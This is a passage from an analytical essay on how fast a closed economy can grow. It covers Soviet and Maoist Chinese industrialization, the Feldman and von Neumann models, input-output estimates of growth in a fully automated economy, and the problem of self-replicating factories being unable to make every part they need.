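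The Great Depression made foreign machinery and technology easier to buy. As other customers stopped ordering, the share of nine leading countries' machinery exports that went to the Soviet Union rose from 17% in 1928–29 to between 45 and 50% in 1932, by Rozengol'ts's figures. *Who Collaborates with the Soviets?* (Jiang and Weber, 2024) finds that financial distress led American firms to sell technology to the Soviet Union. Soviet planners could therefore buy from an outside economy with idle machine shops, which a worldwide buildout could not do.

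### Paying in grain, and the collapse of imports

The Soviet Union paid for the machines with grain, timber, oil and other raw materials. Grain exports rose from almost nothing in 1929 to about 5 million tonnes in 1931, as the government forced peasants onto collective farms and seized more of the harvest. Grain brought in only about a fifth of export earnings, but the government could increase grain exports quickly by taking grain from people who needed it.

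Michael Dohan (1976) argues in *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934* that the later collapse of Soviet trade was unforeseen and beyond the planners' control, although Rozengol'ts presented the fall in imports as the planned result of Soviet success. Many Soviet economists had expected total imports to keep rising. Then the Depression cut the prices of Soviet exports more than those of imports. If the price of grain falls by half and the price of machines by a fifth, buying a machine takes 1.6 times as much grain. Several countries also restricted Soviet goods in 1930–31, and lenders charged high interest. Some estimates of the debts due in 1932 were as high as 582 million roubles, more than the customs figure for machine imports in 1931.

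Dohan's explanation fits the timing better. In February 1933 the government banned imports of many machines it had planned to buy that year, and Soviet analysts were still writing about unmet demand for foreign equipment. But domestic production had made the cuts easier to bear, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

Collectivization had itself added to the need for imports, because peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. By 1935 the country had only 15.4 million horses, less than half the 32.6 million that Markevich and Nafziger give for 1929. In 1930 it imported 23,000 tractors, about twice as many as planned. Much of the money spent on them replaced pulling power that government policy had destroyed.

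### Whether growth survived

Rozengol'ts claimed that construction did not slow when imports fell, but investment fell in 1933, a year of famine. Industry then grew very quickly. Steel output tripled from 5.9 million tonnes in 1932 to 17.7 million in 1937, and most of the growth in national income since 1928 came in 1934–37. Total imports fell from 80% of their 1913 level in 1931 to about 20% by the end of the decade.

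This is the best evidence in either country that fast industrial growth can continue after a large economy stops buying most of its machines abroad. But the economy was still using foreign machines it had already bought. If 5% of equipment wears out each year, 77% of the machines installed in 1932 would still have been working five years later, many of them in factories that were only then reaching full production. Agriculture's recovery from the famine also raised national income.

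Soviet steel output barely grew after 1937. Stalin's purges had removed many engineers and managers, defence spending rose from 8% of national income in 1937 to 18% in 1940, and net investment fell to 15% of national income. These changes could explain the slowdown on their own, though the loss of trade could also have contributed by making foreign machines scarce.

### What Russia might have done instead

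The economic historian Robert Allen judges Soviet industrialization favourably in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He estimates that consumption per head rose by about a fifth between 1928 and the late 1930s, despite a huge increase in investment. He argues that Russia's growth before 1914 had relied on high wheat prices and railway building, which could not last, and that the country would therefore have stayed poor without the revolution and the Five-Year Plans. He attributes the plans' success to investment in heavy industry and to high output targets, which led factories to hire people who had produced little in the villages.

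Allen finds that collectivization, the policy behind the famine, contributed little to industrial growth. He simulates an economy that keeps the investment programme but lets peasants go on farming and selling their produce freely, as they had in the 1920s, and finds that industry would have grown almost as fast.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, use a different method and reach a harsher conclusion. In an economy without barriers, workers move from farms to factories until an extra worker adds as much value in one as in the other. The economists measured how far Russia was from this point in 1885–1913 and 1928–40, did the same for investment, and simulated a Russia that kept its Tsarist barriers and productivity trends. The table shows how Stalin's policies changed welfare relative to that simulation, expressed as an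 equivalent change in consumption.

| Group | Effect of Stalin's policies |
|---|---|
| People living in 1928–40, during those years | −24% |
| A person born in 1928, over a lifetime | −1% |
| A person born in 1940, over a lifetime | +16.5% |

Not all of the short-run loss can be attributed to Stalin, because 14 of the 24 points come from a shortage of capital in 1928 that followed a world war and a civil war. The long-run gain assumes that the Second World War never happened. Neither figure accounts for the suffering from political repression, or for peasants losing more than the average person in the model.

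Other comparisons make Stalin's record look worse. If Russia had followed Japan's path between the wars, a person born in 1928 would have been 31% better off than in the Soviet Union. If Russia had kept the peasant markets of the 1920s and productivity had grown at the Tsarist rate, the result would have been about the same as under Stalin. With Japanese productivity growth, it would have been 20% better.

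In *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2014), a draft of their later article, Cheremukhin and colleagues blame monopolies, which kept factory output and employment low, for most of the barriers in the Tsarist economy. The Soviet government reduced these barriers by ordering factories to expand, but efficiency in both farming and industry fell below its earlier trend. In their simulation, a Russia without monopolies but with its other barriers unchanged produces at least a third more manufactured goods than the Soviet Union did. The published article (2017) also identifies monopoly power and barriers to new firms as the main reasons Tsarist Russia failed to industrialize.

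The efficiency losses can be consistent with the 1.7% a year that Markevich and Nafziger report for the whole economy, because national accounts record the move from farm to factory as higher efficiency. About 30% of the workforce made that move in twelve years.

The main disagreement is over how Russia's economy would have grown without Stalin. Output per head in 1940 was about 50% above its 1913 level, which is growth of 1.5% a year. Allen interprets this as an escape from stagnation, while his critics think Russia was returning to its old trend. Markevich and Nafziger cite a finding that weakens Allen's case. Grain output fell significantly when the army took farm workers in the First World War, even though the army took far fewer people than later left for the factories. Russia may therefore have had little surplus labour to mobilize.

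Both sides compare Stalin's policies with other policies, and Cheremukhin and colleagues take the amount of trade as given, so neither side tests isolation directly. But if Cheremukhin and colleagues are right, bad policy explains much of the shortfall in efficiency that a reader might otherwise blame on the loss of trade.

### Soviet factories in China

After 1949, China turned to the Soviet Union for the kind of help that Soviet planners had bought from capitalist countries twenty years earlier. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) describes the "156 Projects", copies of Soviet factories, of which 139 went ahead. Together they were worth about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. The Soviet Union gave no grants and lent only $300 million, a tenth of what China had asked for, so China had to pay for most of the equipment with exports.

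The Soviet Union struggled to supply machinery for China's new plants. Soviet factories had to make much of it specially and often lacked the capacity, and accidents destroyed some of it before delivery. The two governments filled the plants with old domestic equipment while they waited. China had an outside economy to draw on, but in some industries it wanted more than that economy could readily supply.

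In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China and stopped sending machines. Earlier delays in Soviet aid had been largely accidental, so similar steel plants had received different amounts of help by the time it ended. Giorcelli and Li compared 304 of these plants.

| What the plant had received by 1960 | Plants | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| No Soviet equipment or training | 115 | mostly flat |
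| Equipment only | 91 | 12% above plants with neither after 7 years, no clear difference after 20 |
| Equipment and training | 98 | 19% above plants with equipment only after 20 years, 49% after 40 |

Soviet engineers designed furnaces for Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan as copies of the same plant. Baotou received its furnace and training, and made high-quality steel. Tangshan received only the furnace. A visitor in the early 1960s saw workers there copying Soviet products without understanding them and scrapping much of what they made. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, which kept its old equipment.

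The trained plants also kept improving while China was nearly closed. In the 1960s and 1970s, they developed new steelmaking processes and replaced Soviet machines as they became obsolete. Their suppliers and customers became more productive too. The 49% gain is less relevant to a closed economy because it includes about two decades after China reopened to trade.

These results allow a rough estimate of the output lost because of the withdrawal. If the plants were equally large, and training would have raised output by 19% after 20 years in the 206 plants that missed it, the whole group would have produced about 12% more, which is 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year. The full loss was probably larger, because this estimate leaves out any newer equipment the Soviet Union might have sent later.

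### The Great Leap Forward and growth to 1978

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, two years before the Soviet experts left. The government merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of farm workers to build dams and make iron in small furnaces. Much of the iron was useless. Grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. Famine was already widespread when the experts left, so their departure cannot have caused it.

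It is harder to tell how much of China's industrial slump came from the Soviet withdrawal and how much from the Great Leap Forward. Reported steel output rose from 5.4 million tonnes in 1957 to 18.7 million in 1960, then fell to 6.7 million in 1962. The withdrawal disrupted unfinished plants, but much of the earlier output had come from the Leap's steel campaign, which China could not have sustained anyway.

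On official figures, China's GDP fell by 27% in 1961 and 6% in 1962, then grew by about 15% a year in 1963–65 without Soviet help. This was mostly recovery, since GDP passed its 1960 level only in 1965. GDP fell again in 1967 and 1968, during the political violence of the Cultural Revolution. Both slumps followed domestic campaigns.

China's official GDP growth averaged about 6% a year over 1952–78, while Maddison's estimate is 4.4%. Official industrial growth was about 11% a year. China was not fully closed during this period. It bought some complete factories from Japan and Western Europe in the 1960s, and in 1973 it began a $4.3 billion programme of plant imports that included large fertilizer works.

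### The human cost and forced saving

The Soviet famine of the early 1930s killed roughly 5.5 to 8 million people, with the worst losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The campaign against better-off peasants affected another five to six million, and the government exiled or killed many of them. The police executed about 680,000 people in 1937–38. Estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959–61 range from about 15 to 45 million, and many are near 30 million. The Cultural Revolution killed perhaps one to two million more.

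Both governments exported grain while people starved. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Soviet Grain Exports* notes that Soviet exports paid for industrial equipment and continued through the famine of 1932–33. The Soviet Union exported about 1.7 million tonnes in 1932, enough to feed about 7 million people for a year. China exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959.

Because of these policies, growth in national income also overstates growth in household consumption. Soviet households received 82% of national income in 1928 but only 55% in 1937. If national income grew by 6% a year, it rose by nearly 70% over the period, while household consumption rose by only about 14%. The state took the difference for investment, defence and its own services by paying farmers little for their grain and holding down real wages.

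To estimate roughly how much this added to growth, suppose capital was worth twice annual output and received 34% of income. Raising net investment from 10% to 23% of output would then raise capital growth from 5% to 11.5% a year. The extra 6.5 points of capital growth would add about 2.2 points to output growth. A closed economy whose people chose how much to save might have missed much of that extra output growth.

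Famine can raise growth in output per head by reducing the population. If deaths lower the population by 4% and output stays the same, output per head rises by about 4%, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over twelve years. Growth per head is therefore a poor measure of success here, although in practice famine and forced collectivization also damaged output.

### Against the open economies

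In Maddison's figures, Soviet income per head in 1928 was close to South Korea's in 1963. China was much poorer in 1952, so its own growth after 1978 may be the best comparison. The growth rates below are approximate.

| Economy | Period | GDP per head | Steel output | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928–40 | 3.7% | 13% | 21% |
| South Korea | 1963–75 | 7.5% | over 20% | 20% |
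| Japan | 1950–70 | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| China | 1952–78 | 2–4% | 13% | 15% |
| China | 1978–2010 | 6–9% | 10% | 9% |

Income per head grew about half as fast in the two nearly closed economies as in the open ones, but steel and electricity output grew at broadly similar rates. A country can therefore expand heavy industry by more than 10% a year for over a decade with very few foreign customers, at least if it has first bought machines and training abroad. This is relevant to an AI-directed buildout because its advocates forecast physical output rather than household income. Steel tonnage still overstates the planned economies' performance, because it includes the flawed steel from plants like Tangshan.

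The gap in income per head does not show how much isolation reduced incomes in the Soviet Union and Maoist China. Collectivization, political terror, preparation for war and poor incentives all held both countries back, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of so many causes. The two cases also do not show how fast a closed economy could grow with better policies, or with machines that could replace its workers.

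China's faster growth after 1978 does not isolate the effect of trade either, because farmers regained control of their plots and factories gained more freedom to sell at market prices as the country opened up. Zhu estimates that farming accounted for a large part of the early gain in efficiency, which suggests that China benefited from ending bad policies at home well before exports became a large part of its economy.

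## Calculating how fast a closed economy can reproduce its machines

Economists can calculate directly, rather than infer from the Soviet and Chinese records, how fast a closed economy could expand. They need to know how much equipment each industry uses and how much new equipment goes into making more equipment.

### Feldman's two industries

Grigory Feldman, an engineer at the Soviet planning agency, made one of the first such calculations with his 1928 model. His article, translated as *National Income and Its Growth*, examines how much the population could consume, and how fast that amount could grow, given the structure of the economy. The American economist Evsey Domar introduced the model to Western readers in 1957.

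The model has no foreign trade and two industries, one making machines and the other making consumer goods. *Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* (2019) lists the main assumptions: installed machines cannot move between the industries, each industry needs a fixed amount of equipment per unit of extra output, and there are always enough workers. The planner decides only how to divide new machines between the two industries.

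Suppose the machine industry has K machines and needs v of them to make one machine a year. It then makes K/v machines a year. If it keeps a share λ of these and a fraction δ of its own machines wears out, then

growth of the machine industry = λ/v − δ

With v = 2 and 5% wear, the machine industry grows by 5% a year if it keeps 20% of new machines, by 25% if it keeps 60%, and by 45% if it keeps them all. The consumer industry gets all its machines from the machine industry, so in the long run it grows at the same rate. For growth to be steady, planners must divide new machines between the two industries in the same proportion as existing ones. The HET Website, a reference on the history of economic thought, calls this Feldman's second theorem.

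The table shows an economy that starts with 40 machines in the machine industry and 160 in the consumer industry. Each industry makes one unit a year for every two machines it has.

| Year | Consumer goods if the machine industry keeps 20% | Consumer goods if it keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 84 | 80 |
| 5 | 102 | 92 |
| 8 | 118 | 124 |
| 10 | 130 | 164 |

Households are worse off for seven years and better off after that, which was the economic case for the Soviet emphasis on heavy industry.

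Growth also rises if v falls. A second shift would halve v, and an economy keeping 60% of its machines would then grow by 55% a year instead of 25%. *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* reports that Feldman urged Soviet planners to make better use of existing equipment until they could enlarge the machine industry. A second shift needs a second set of workers. The Soviet Union could take them from its farms, but an automated economy would have to build them.

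### Von Neumann's growth rate

Making machines requires steel, making steel requires ore and electricity, and producing those requires more machines. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to handle such loops in a 1930s paper, published in English in 1945. His model is a list of production processes, each of which turns one bundle of goods into another over a fixed period. A machine that survives the period counts as one of the outputs, now one period older.

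Von Neumann then looked for the mix of processes that makes the output of all goods grow together as fast as possible when the economy reinvests everything beyond what production uses up. The goods in shortest supply set this rate. Any good whose output grows faster piles up, and its price falls to zero.

An input-output table supplies the numbers for a real economy. For every good,

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in place

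In a two-industry example, making one unit of steel a year uses up 0.2 units of steel and requires 2 machines. Making one machine a year uses up 0.4 units of steel and requires 1 machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| | Yearly output | Steel used | Machines in place | Machines worn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel industry | 50 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Machine industry | 100 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
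| Total | – | 50 | 200 | 20 |

All the steel goes into making steel or machines. Of the 100 new machines, 20 replace worn-out ones and 80 are left for expansion. The economy therefore grows by 80/200 = 40% a year.

It could not grow this fast with the wrong mix. If 150 of the 200 machines were in the steelworks, the other 50 would make only 50 machines a year. Twenty of those would be replacements, leaving 30 to add to the original 200, so the economy would grow by 15% while unused steel piled up. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's American economy makes too little machinery and raw metal to grow as fast as possible, and would need years to change its mix.

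With hundreds of industries the balance becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of every industry, A is the materials used per unit of output, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B is the equipment needed. A computer finds the growth rate g for which some mix of positive outputs satisfies every row.

### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* makes this calculation with the 2017 US input-output tables, using 398 industries. It combines the tables with official figures on each industry's equipment and buildings, and adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry uses. This capital totals about $34 trillion.

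It then replaces every worker with robots and servers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four full-time people. A data-centre server costing $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, does the mental work of about 130 people. The server figure depends on an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, which could be a hundred times too high or too low.

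The growth this capital allows depends on how many hours a week it runs, so the calculation covers four cases. In the emergency case, plants run around the clock except for maintenance, and in the last case they never stop. The table gives continuous annual growth rates, with doubling times in months in brackets. At a rate of 0.69, output doubles in a year. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

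| | Today's use | Full capacity in existing shifts | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14) | 0.77 (11) | 0.85 (10) | 1.38 (6) |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 (15) | 0.72 (12) | 0.79 (11) | 1.26 (7) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16) | 0.64 (13) | 0.70 (12) | 1.20 (7) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 (18) | 0.55 (15) | 0.59 (14) | 0.95 (9) |
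| Household consumption | 0.23 (36) | 0.30 (28) | 0.32 (26) | 0.57 (15) |

An automated economy would probably run its machines for longer than in the emergency case but for less than the full 168 hours a week, since robots can change tools and make repairs faster than people. Machines that run longer may wear out faster, which would lower the free-labour rate by about 0.025 in the emergency case and 0.09 in the 168-hour case.

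Robots and computers barely slow growth because they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time before counting the other costs would be 25 months with today's use of equipment, 18 months in the emergency case and 12 months at 168 hours a week. In the mining row, mines and wells are assumed to need twice as much capital as today, to allow for depletion and a switch to cleaner power.

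#### Construction delays

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, the steel in a factory that takes two years to open could have gone into machines that more than doubled in number by then. In the simplest case, where all new capital has the same delay,

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If the growth rate would be 0.79 without delays, a one-year delay lowers it to 0.49. Doubling the factories' productivity would then raise it only to 0.75, because the same delay reduces growth more when growth is faster.

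The American calculation uses an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. If buildings had an average delay of two years and equipment had none, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

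#### Consumption and saving

The last row uses a standard formula for how much a society should save:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate)/θ

The discount rate measures how much less people value future consumption than present consumption, perhaps because they may not live to enjoy it. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The results correspond to a discount rate of about 10% a year and a θ of about 1.5. At 168 hours a week, for example, (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.57.

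This means reinvesting between half and two thirds of output after replacing worn-out equipment. No catch-up country in this comparison saved that much. China saved about half its income by 2010, but part of that went to replacing old equipment.

The growth rate is roughly proportional to the share of output reinvested. In the emergency case with delays, reinvesting a quarter gives a growth rate of 0.59 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15 a year, a doubling time of nearly five years. The world now saves about 27% of its output, of which perhaps 15 points replace worn-out capital. The other 12 points are about 14% of the output left after replacement. A fully automated economy that reinvested only that 14% would grow by about 9% a year, close to the catch-up rates.

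Competition may push owners to reinvest most of their output, as Binder argues, but a high saving rate depends on who receives the income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, distinguish whether machines can reproduce from whether their owners can pay for it. Automation can lower wages, which reduces the workers' savings that helped fund it.

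Suppose continued automation needs investment of 30 a year, and owners save 20 and workers 10. If automation cuts workers' savings to 4 and raises owners' savings to 23, total savings fall 3 short of the required investment, even though the machines work. Once owners save 30, they can fund automation without workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring this point closer even when it slightly lowers total output, if enough income moves to the owners of machines.

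### Faster estimates and cruder ones

The 2017 production methods suit an economy in which labour is expensive, so the third part of the series asks how much faster growth could be if firms chose other methods that already exist or once existed. It makes four changes:

- removing offices, driver cabs, payroll departments and other things that exist only because people work there
- bringing average plants closer to the best ones
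- building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner
- using more robots and fewer specialized machines

The first change alone gives a rate of 0.88, assuming AI also shortens construction delays. All four changes together give a rate between 1.28 and 1.41, or a doubling time of six to seven months.

The free-labour growth rate calculated from American input-output tables has more than halved since 1947, when the tables begin. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne, so if robots are cheap, the old mill could be the better design for fast growth. Choosing the best method for each product from five years of tables, together with the first three changes, raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84, a doubling time of about five months.

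The central range for the growth rate in the third part is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. This range is less certain than the estimate of about a year. The limits on cheaper equipment come from engineering judgements by an AI model, Claude, rather than measurements. Machines made in 1947 and 2017 are also hard to compare, even after adjusting for inflation.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used a simpler method to estimate a doubling time of around a year, based on how long factories and robots take to produce output worth what they cost. Such payback calculations need to include everything a robot works with. Binder's six-week payback time counts only the $30,000 robot. Suppose the robot works with $500,000 of machines and buildings, and the whole installation earns $400,000 a year after subtracting the costs of materials and wear. Payback on the $530,000 total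 then takes 530/400 = 1.3 years. An economy of such installations would grow at a rate of 1/1.3, or about 0.75 a year, and double in 11 months.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the same gap between single industries and the whole economy. It calculates how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including the inputs that suppliers need. This takes 29 days for machine-tool makers and 18 for steelmakers. The whole economy grows at a rate of no more than 1.15 a year, because every industry has to expand together. Free energy would raise this rate only to about 1.5, while running everything on today's solar panels would lower it to 0.48.

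The fourth part also sketches a power system of short-lived solar panels that could reproduce itself in weeks. That estimate covers only energy and depends on cells that nobody yet makes at scale. It shows that today's power plants are far from the physical limit, but not that a whole economy could double in weeks.

### Imports and other countries

The United States imports a large share of its machinery and electronics. An input-output calculation that ignored those imports would treat them as free. In the two-industry example, suppose machine makers import half their steel and the table records only the domestic half. Each machine then appears to require 0.2 units of steel instead of 0.4. To make 100 machines, the economy appears to need only 25 units of steel output and 150 machines, so growth appears to be 100/150 − 10% = 57% a year instead of 40%.

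The American calculation avoids this mistake. Its table lists everything each industry uses, including imports, and its capital figures include foreign machines. The calculation then requires the expanding economy to make all of these goods itself, so the result already accounts for the lack of an outside supplier.

A smaller problem is that the calculation assumes American industry could replace an imported product using the methods it now uses for the same broad category. Foreign factories may be better at making the imported product or may specialize in a different version. If replacing the imported half of the steel took twice as many resources, machine makers would in effect need 0.6 units of steel per machine, and growth would fall from 40% to 30%. Eight of the 398 industries, including several accounting entries for imports, also have no capital requirement, which makes the result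 slightly too high.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, with a coarser table of 45 industries. After excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, the average rate is 0.54, or doubling in 15 months. Rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Japan's rate is 0.50. The United States' rate is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed American table.

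These results make it unlikely that the American figure is peculiar to one country's statistics. Small trading countries are also not consistently faster, as they might be if the method overlooked imports. Belgium and the Netherlands are at 0.64, but Austria is at 0.44. However, all 18 countries buy from much the same foreign suppliers, and the sample excludes China because Binder could not find reliable data for it. A single table for the whole world would be a better test because it would have no imports to replace.

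### What money values and averages can hide

Input-output tables record dollars instead of tonnes, but this doesn't change the calculated growth rate as long as every buyer pays the same price for the same product. Suppose the price of steel doubles in the two-industry example. Machine makers now spend 0.8 on steel for each machine instead of 0.4, but steelmakers need only half as many machines for each dollar of output. The two changes cancel, and growth is still 40%. The same is true of any price, including one inflated by a monopoly.

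The calculation can go wrong when one category contains different products. The "machinery" an oil company buys may have little in common with the machinery a chip factory buys, so a dollar moved from one to the other does not buy the same equipment. The American table is fairly detailed about materials, but it gives capital needs for only about 70 broad industry groups.

Averages can also hide a scarce component. If a bearing makes up 0.1% of the cost of every machine, it hardly affects the calculated growth rate. But if bearing makers can expand by only 20% a year, the number of machines can't grow any faster until someone finds a substitute or builds bearing factories more quickly. The calculation assumes such suppliers already have the right capacity and that more spending can expand them as fast as everything else.

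Readers of the series raised this concern about advanced computer chips. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so it could receive much more investment. This addresses cost but not how quickly engineers could build and start up many more chip factories. The fourth part accepts that robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy or raw materials do.

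### Objections to the growth models

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that automation would be complete enough for this kind of growth. It treats production as a series of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Machines have improved much faster than people, but the tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from those that improve quickly. By the paper's preliminary estimates, American private business would have lost 87% of its efficiency growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had automated no new tasks after 1950.

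Binder answers that workers who lose their jobs to machines could move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, this would take about five years, and he expects AI to automate the remaining tasks by then.

This answer works only if most people can learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks use 5% of today's workforce but only 10% of all workers could do them, production can only double before it runs out of qualified workers. Even so, the fastest-growing industries need relatively few kinds of work. Building steelworks doesn't require automating nursing or teaching, but robots would have to repair a furnace or install a power line without help.

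Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues more broadly that models like Erdil and Besiroglu's depend on output at least doubling when all machines and AI workers double, and that growth eventually slows if output falls even slightly short of this. He also doubts that research can make up the difference, citing an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years.

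Clancy and Besiroglu give the usual reason to expect output to double when inputs double. A second steelworks with the same equipment, workers and methods should make as much steel as the first. Land and minerals cannot double, so Hammond is right about the very long run. Over a few doublings, a small shortfall matters much less. In the earlier calculation, a fixed input with a 5% share still left 89% of the original return after capital had grown tenfold. Binder's estimates assume no new inventions after full automation, so slower research does not weaken them either.

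Hammond also points out that migrants from poor countries close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. He takes this as evidence that technology and institutions do more to make a country rich than accumulated capital or skills. Copying an American factory would reproduce its technology, but not the working courts, land rights or electricity regulators that the input-output table assumes. Rich countries already have these institutions, but they might not cope with a doubling every year.

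He also notes that China's growth of 10% a year started from a low base. He compares growth of 30% in a rich economy to accelerating a car from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, whereas accelerating from 0 to 60 would be survivable. The analogy fits institutions better than production, because a small steelworks and a large industry can both double by building copies, though the large industry will run into land and supply limits sooner.

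Erdil and Besiroglu themselves advise against high confidence in explosive growth, because their models extend far beyond tested conditions. Someone who reposted a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) similarly thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but say very little about how likely it is. The input-output method is arguably more realistic than most growth models because it uses production methods that factories have actually run. But nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the work, or one that reinvests nearly everything.

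### Why the rate can exceed catch-up growth

The growth rates are high because annual output is large relative to the capital that produces it. In 2017 the United States produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services with about $34 trillion of industrial capital and public infrastructure. If it could have turned all that output into more of the same capital, the stock would have grown by 57% a year before subtracting wear. The detailed calculation gives a rate similar to this rough estimate, assuming that labour is free and equipment is used as much as it is today.

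By the same arithmetic, if South Korea's capital was worth 1.5 times its annual output in the late 1960s, turning all output into capital would have meant growth of 1/1.5 − 5% = 62% a year. South Koreans had to consume some of their output, however, and each new factory needed workers. Trade let the country get better machines and exchange goods such as shirts for looms, but it could not remove either limit.

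Without automation, reinvesting more would not have sustained rapid growth. If people in the simple Feldman economy consumed nothing, the workforce stayed fixed, and capital received 40% of income, diminishing returns would cut output growth from an initial 18% a year to less than 7% once capital had quadrupled.

If production were fully automated but the world's rate of net reinvestment stayed the same, output would grow by about 9% a year, which is also well short of doubling annually. However, automation would keep extra investment profitable as capital accumulates, so owners would have a reason to reinvest much more. Trammell and Korinek similarly find from growth theory that automating production alone, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

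The most important assumption is therefore that all the work needed to make machines is automated. Making robots and computers ten times as expensive lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, while including the estimated costs of mining and delays instead lowers it to 0.59. All three rates are far above any catch-up rate. But if an essential task still needs people and too few workers are available, growth falls towards the rate at which people can do more of that task, however quickly factories can copy everything else.

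## Checking whether every essential part can be made inside

An economy with a high average growth rate can still stall for lack of one cheap part that barely shows up in input-output averages. In 2021, carmakers around the world halted assembly lines because they could not get chips that cost a few dollars each.

Engineers use the term closure for the share of a production system's own parts and materials that the system can make for itself. A system with 99% closure cannot build a complete copy of itself if the supplier of the last 1% stops delivering.

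### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA study group examined closure in 1980 while designing a factory that would reproduce itself on the Moon. Its report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" of robots, furnaces and machine shops that mines lunar soil and makes 100 tons of similar equipment a year. If every factory built one copy of itself a year, there would be about 131,000 factories after 18 years. If they helped build each other's copies, there could be 37 million, together making nearly 4 billion tons a year, roughly as much as all human industry at the time.

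Those figures assume full closure, meaning that the factory makes all its own parts, generates all its own power and controls every step without help from Earth. For each part, the designers had to ask whether the factory could make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

Filling one gap can open others, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires r new kinds on average. The complete list then has

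N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r)

kinds of part if r is less than one. A list of 1,000 grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is one or more, the list never ends.

The last few per cent are also the hardest for raw materials. The amount of soil needed for each kilogram of machine is

element's share of the machine ÷ (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Soil on the lunar plains is about 13% iron but contains only 14 parts per million of copper, and the NASA group assumed that the factory would recover 93% of each. If a machine is 60% iron and 1% copper, making each kilogram of it takes 5 kg of soil for the iron but about 750 kg for the copper.

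The group estimated that 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product would be enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure would take 45 kg for a factory designed around 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kg for the 84 elements that American industry used. The group concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10%. Engineers called these imports "vitamin parts". They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

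Designers can also avoid parts that are difficult to make. The engineer Alex Ellery proposes a self-replicating machine based on electric motors and vacuum tubes, which are much easier to make than chips. But a computer built from vacuum tubes would be far too slow and bulky to run today's AI models.

### Buying the last 2%

Suppose an AI-directed industrial zone builds $100 billion of equipment a year and doubles its output every year. It makes 98% of the parts by value and buys the other 2%. Outside companies make $50 billion of those parts a year and can expand by 10% a year.

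| Year | Equipment built, $ billion | Parts the zone must buy, $ billion | Total outside production of those parts, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 61 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 32 | 73 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 81 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 128 | 89 |

At first the zone buys only 4% of what the outside companies make. By the sixth year it needs more than they can produce, even if they sell to nobody else. Its growth then falls to 10% a year unless it learns to make more of the parts it buys or use fewer of them. To keep doubling, it would have to cut the share of its equipment that it buys by 45% every year. Starting with 99% closure instead of 98% would delay the shortage by only about 14 months.

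Price changes can also alter closure by value, even if the factories stay the same. If the shortage raised the price of the bought parts tenfold, they would go from $2 of every $100 of equipment to $20 of every $118, and closure would fall from 98% to 83%.

### Zones, countries and the world

Any single firm or industrial zone depends heavily on outside suppliers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, relies on more than ten thousand suppliers, according to Dylan Patel, head of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. A large country or a bloc of allies can make far more for itself. South Korea filled its gaps with imported machines, but other governments can block such imports, as the United States and its allies have done with China.

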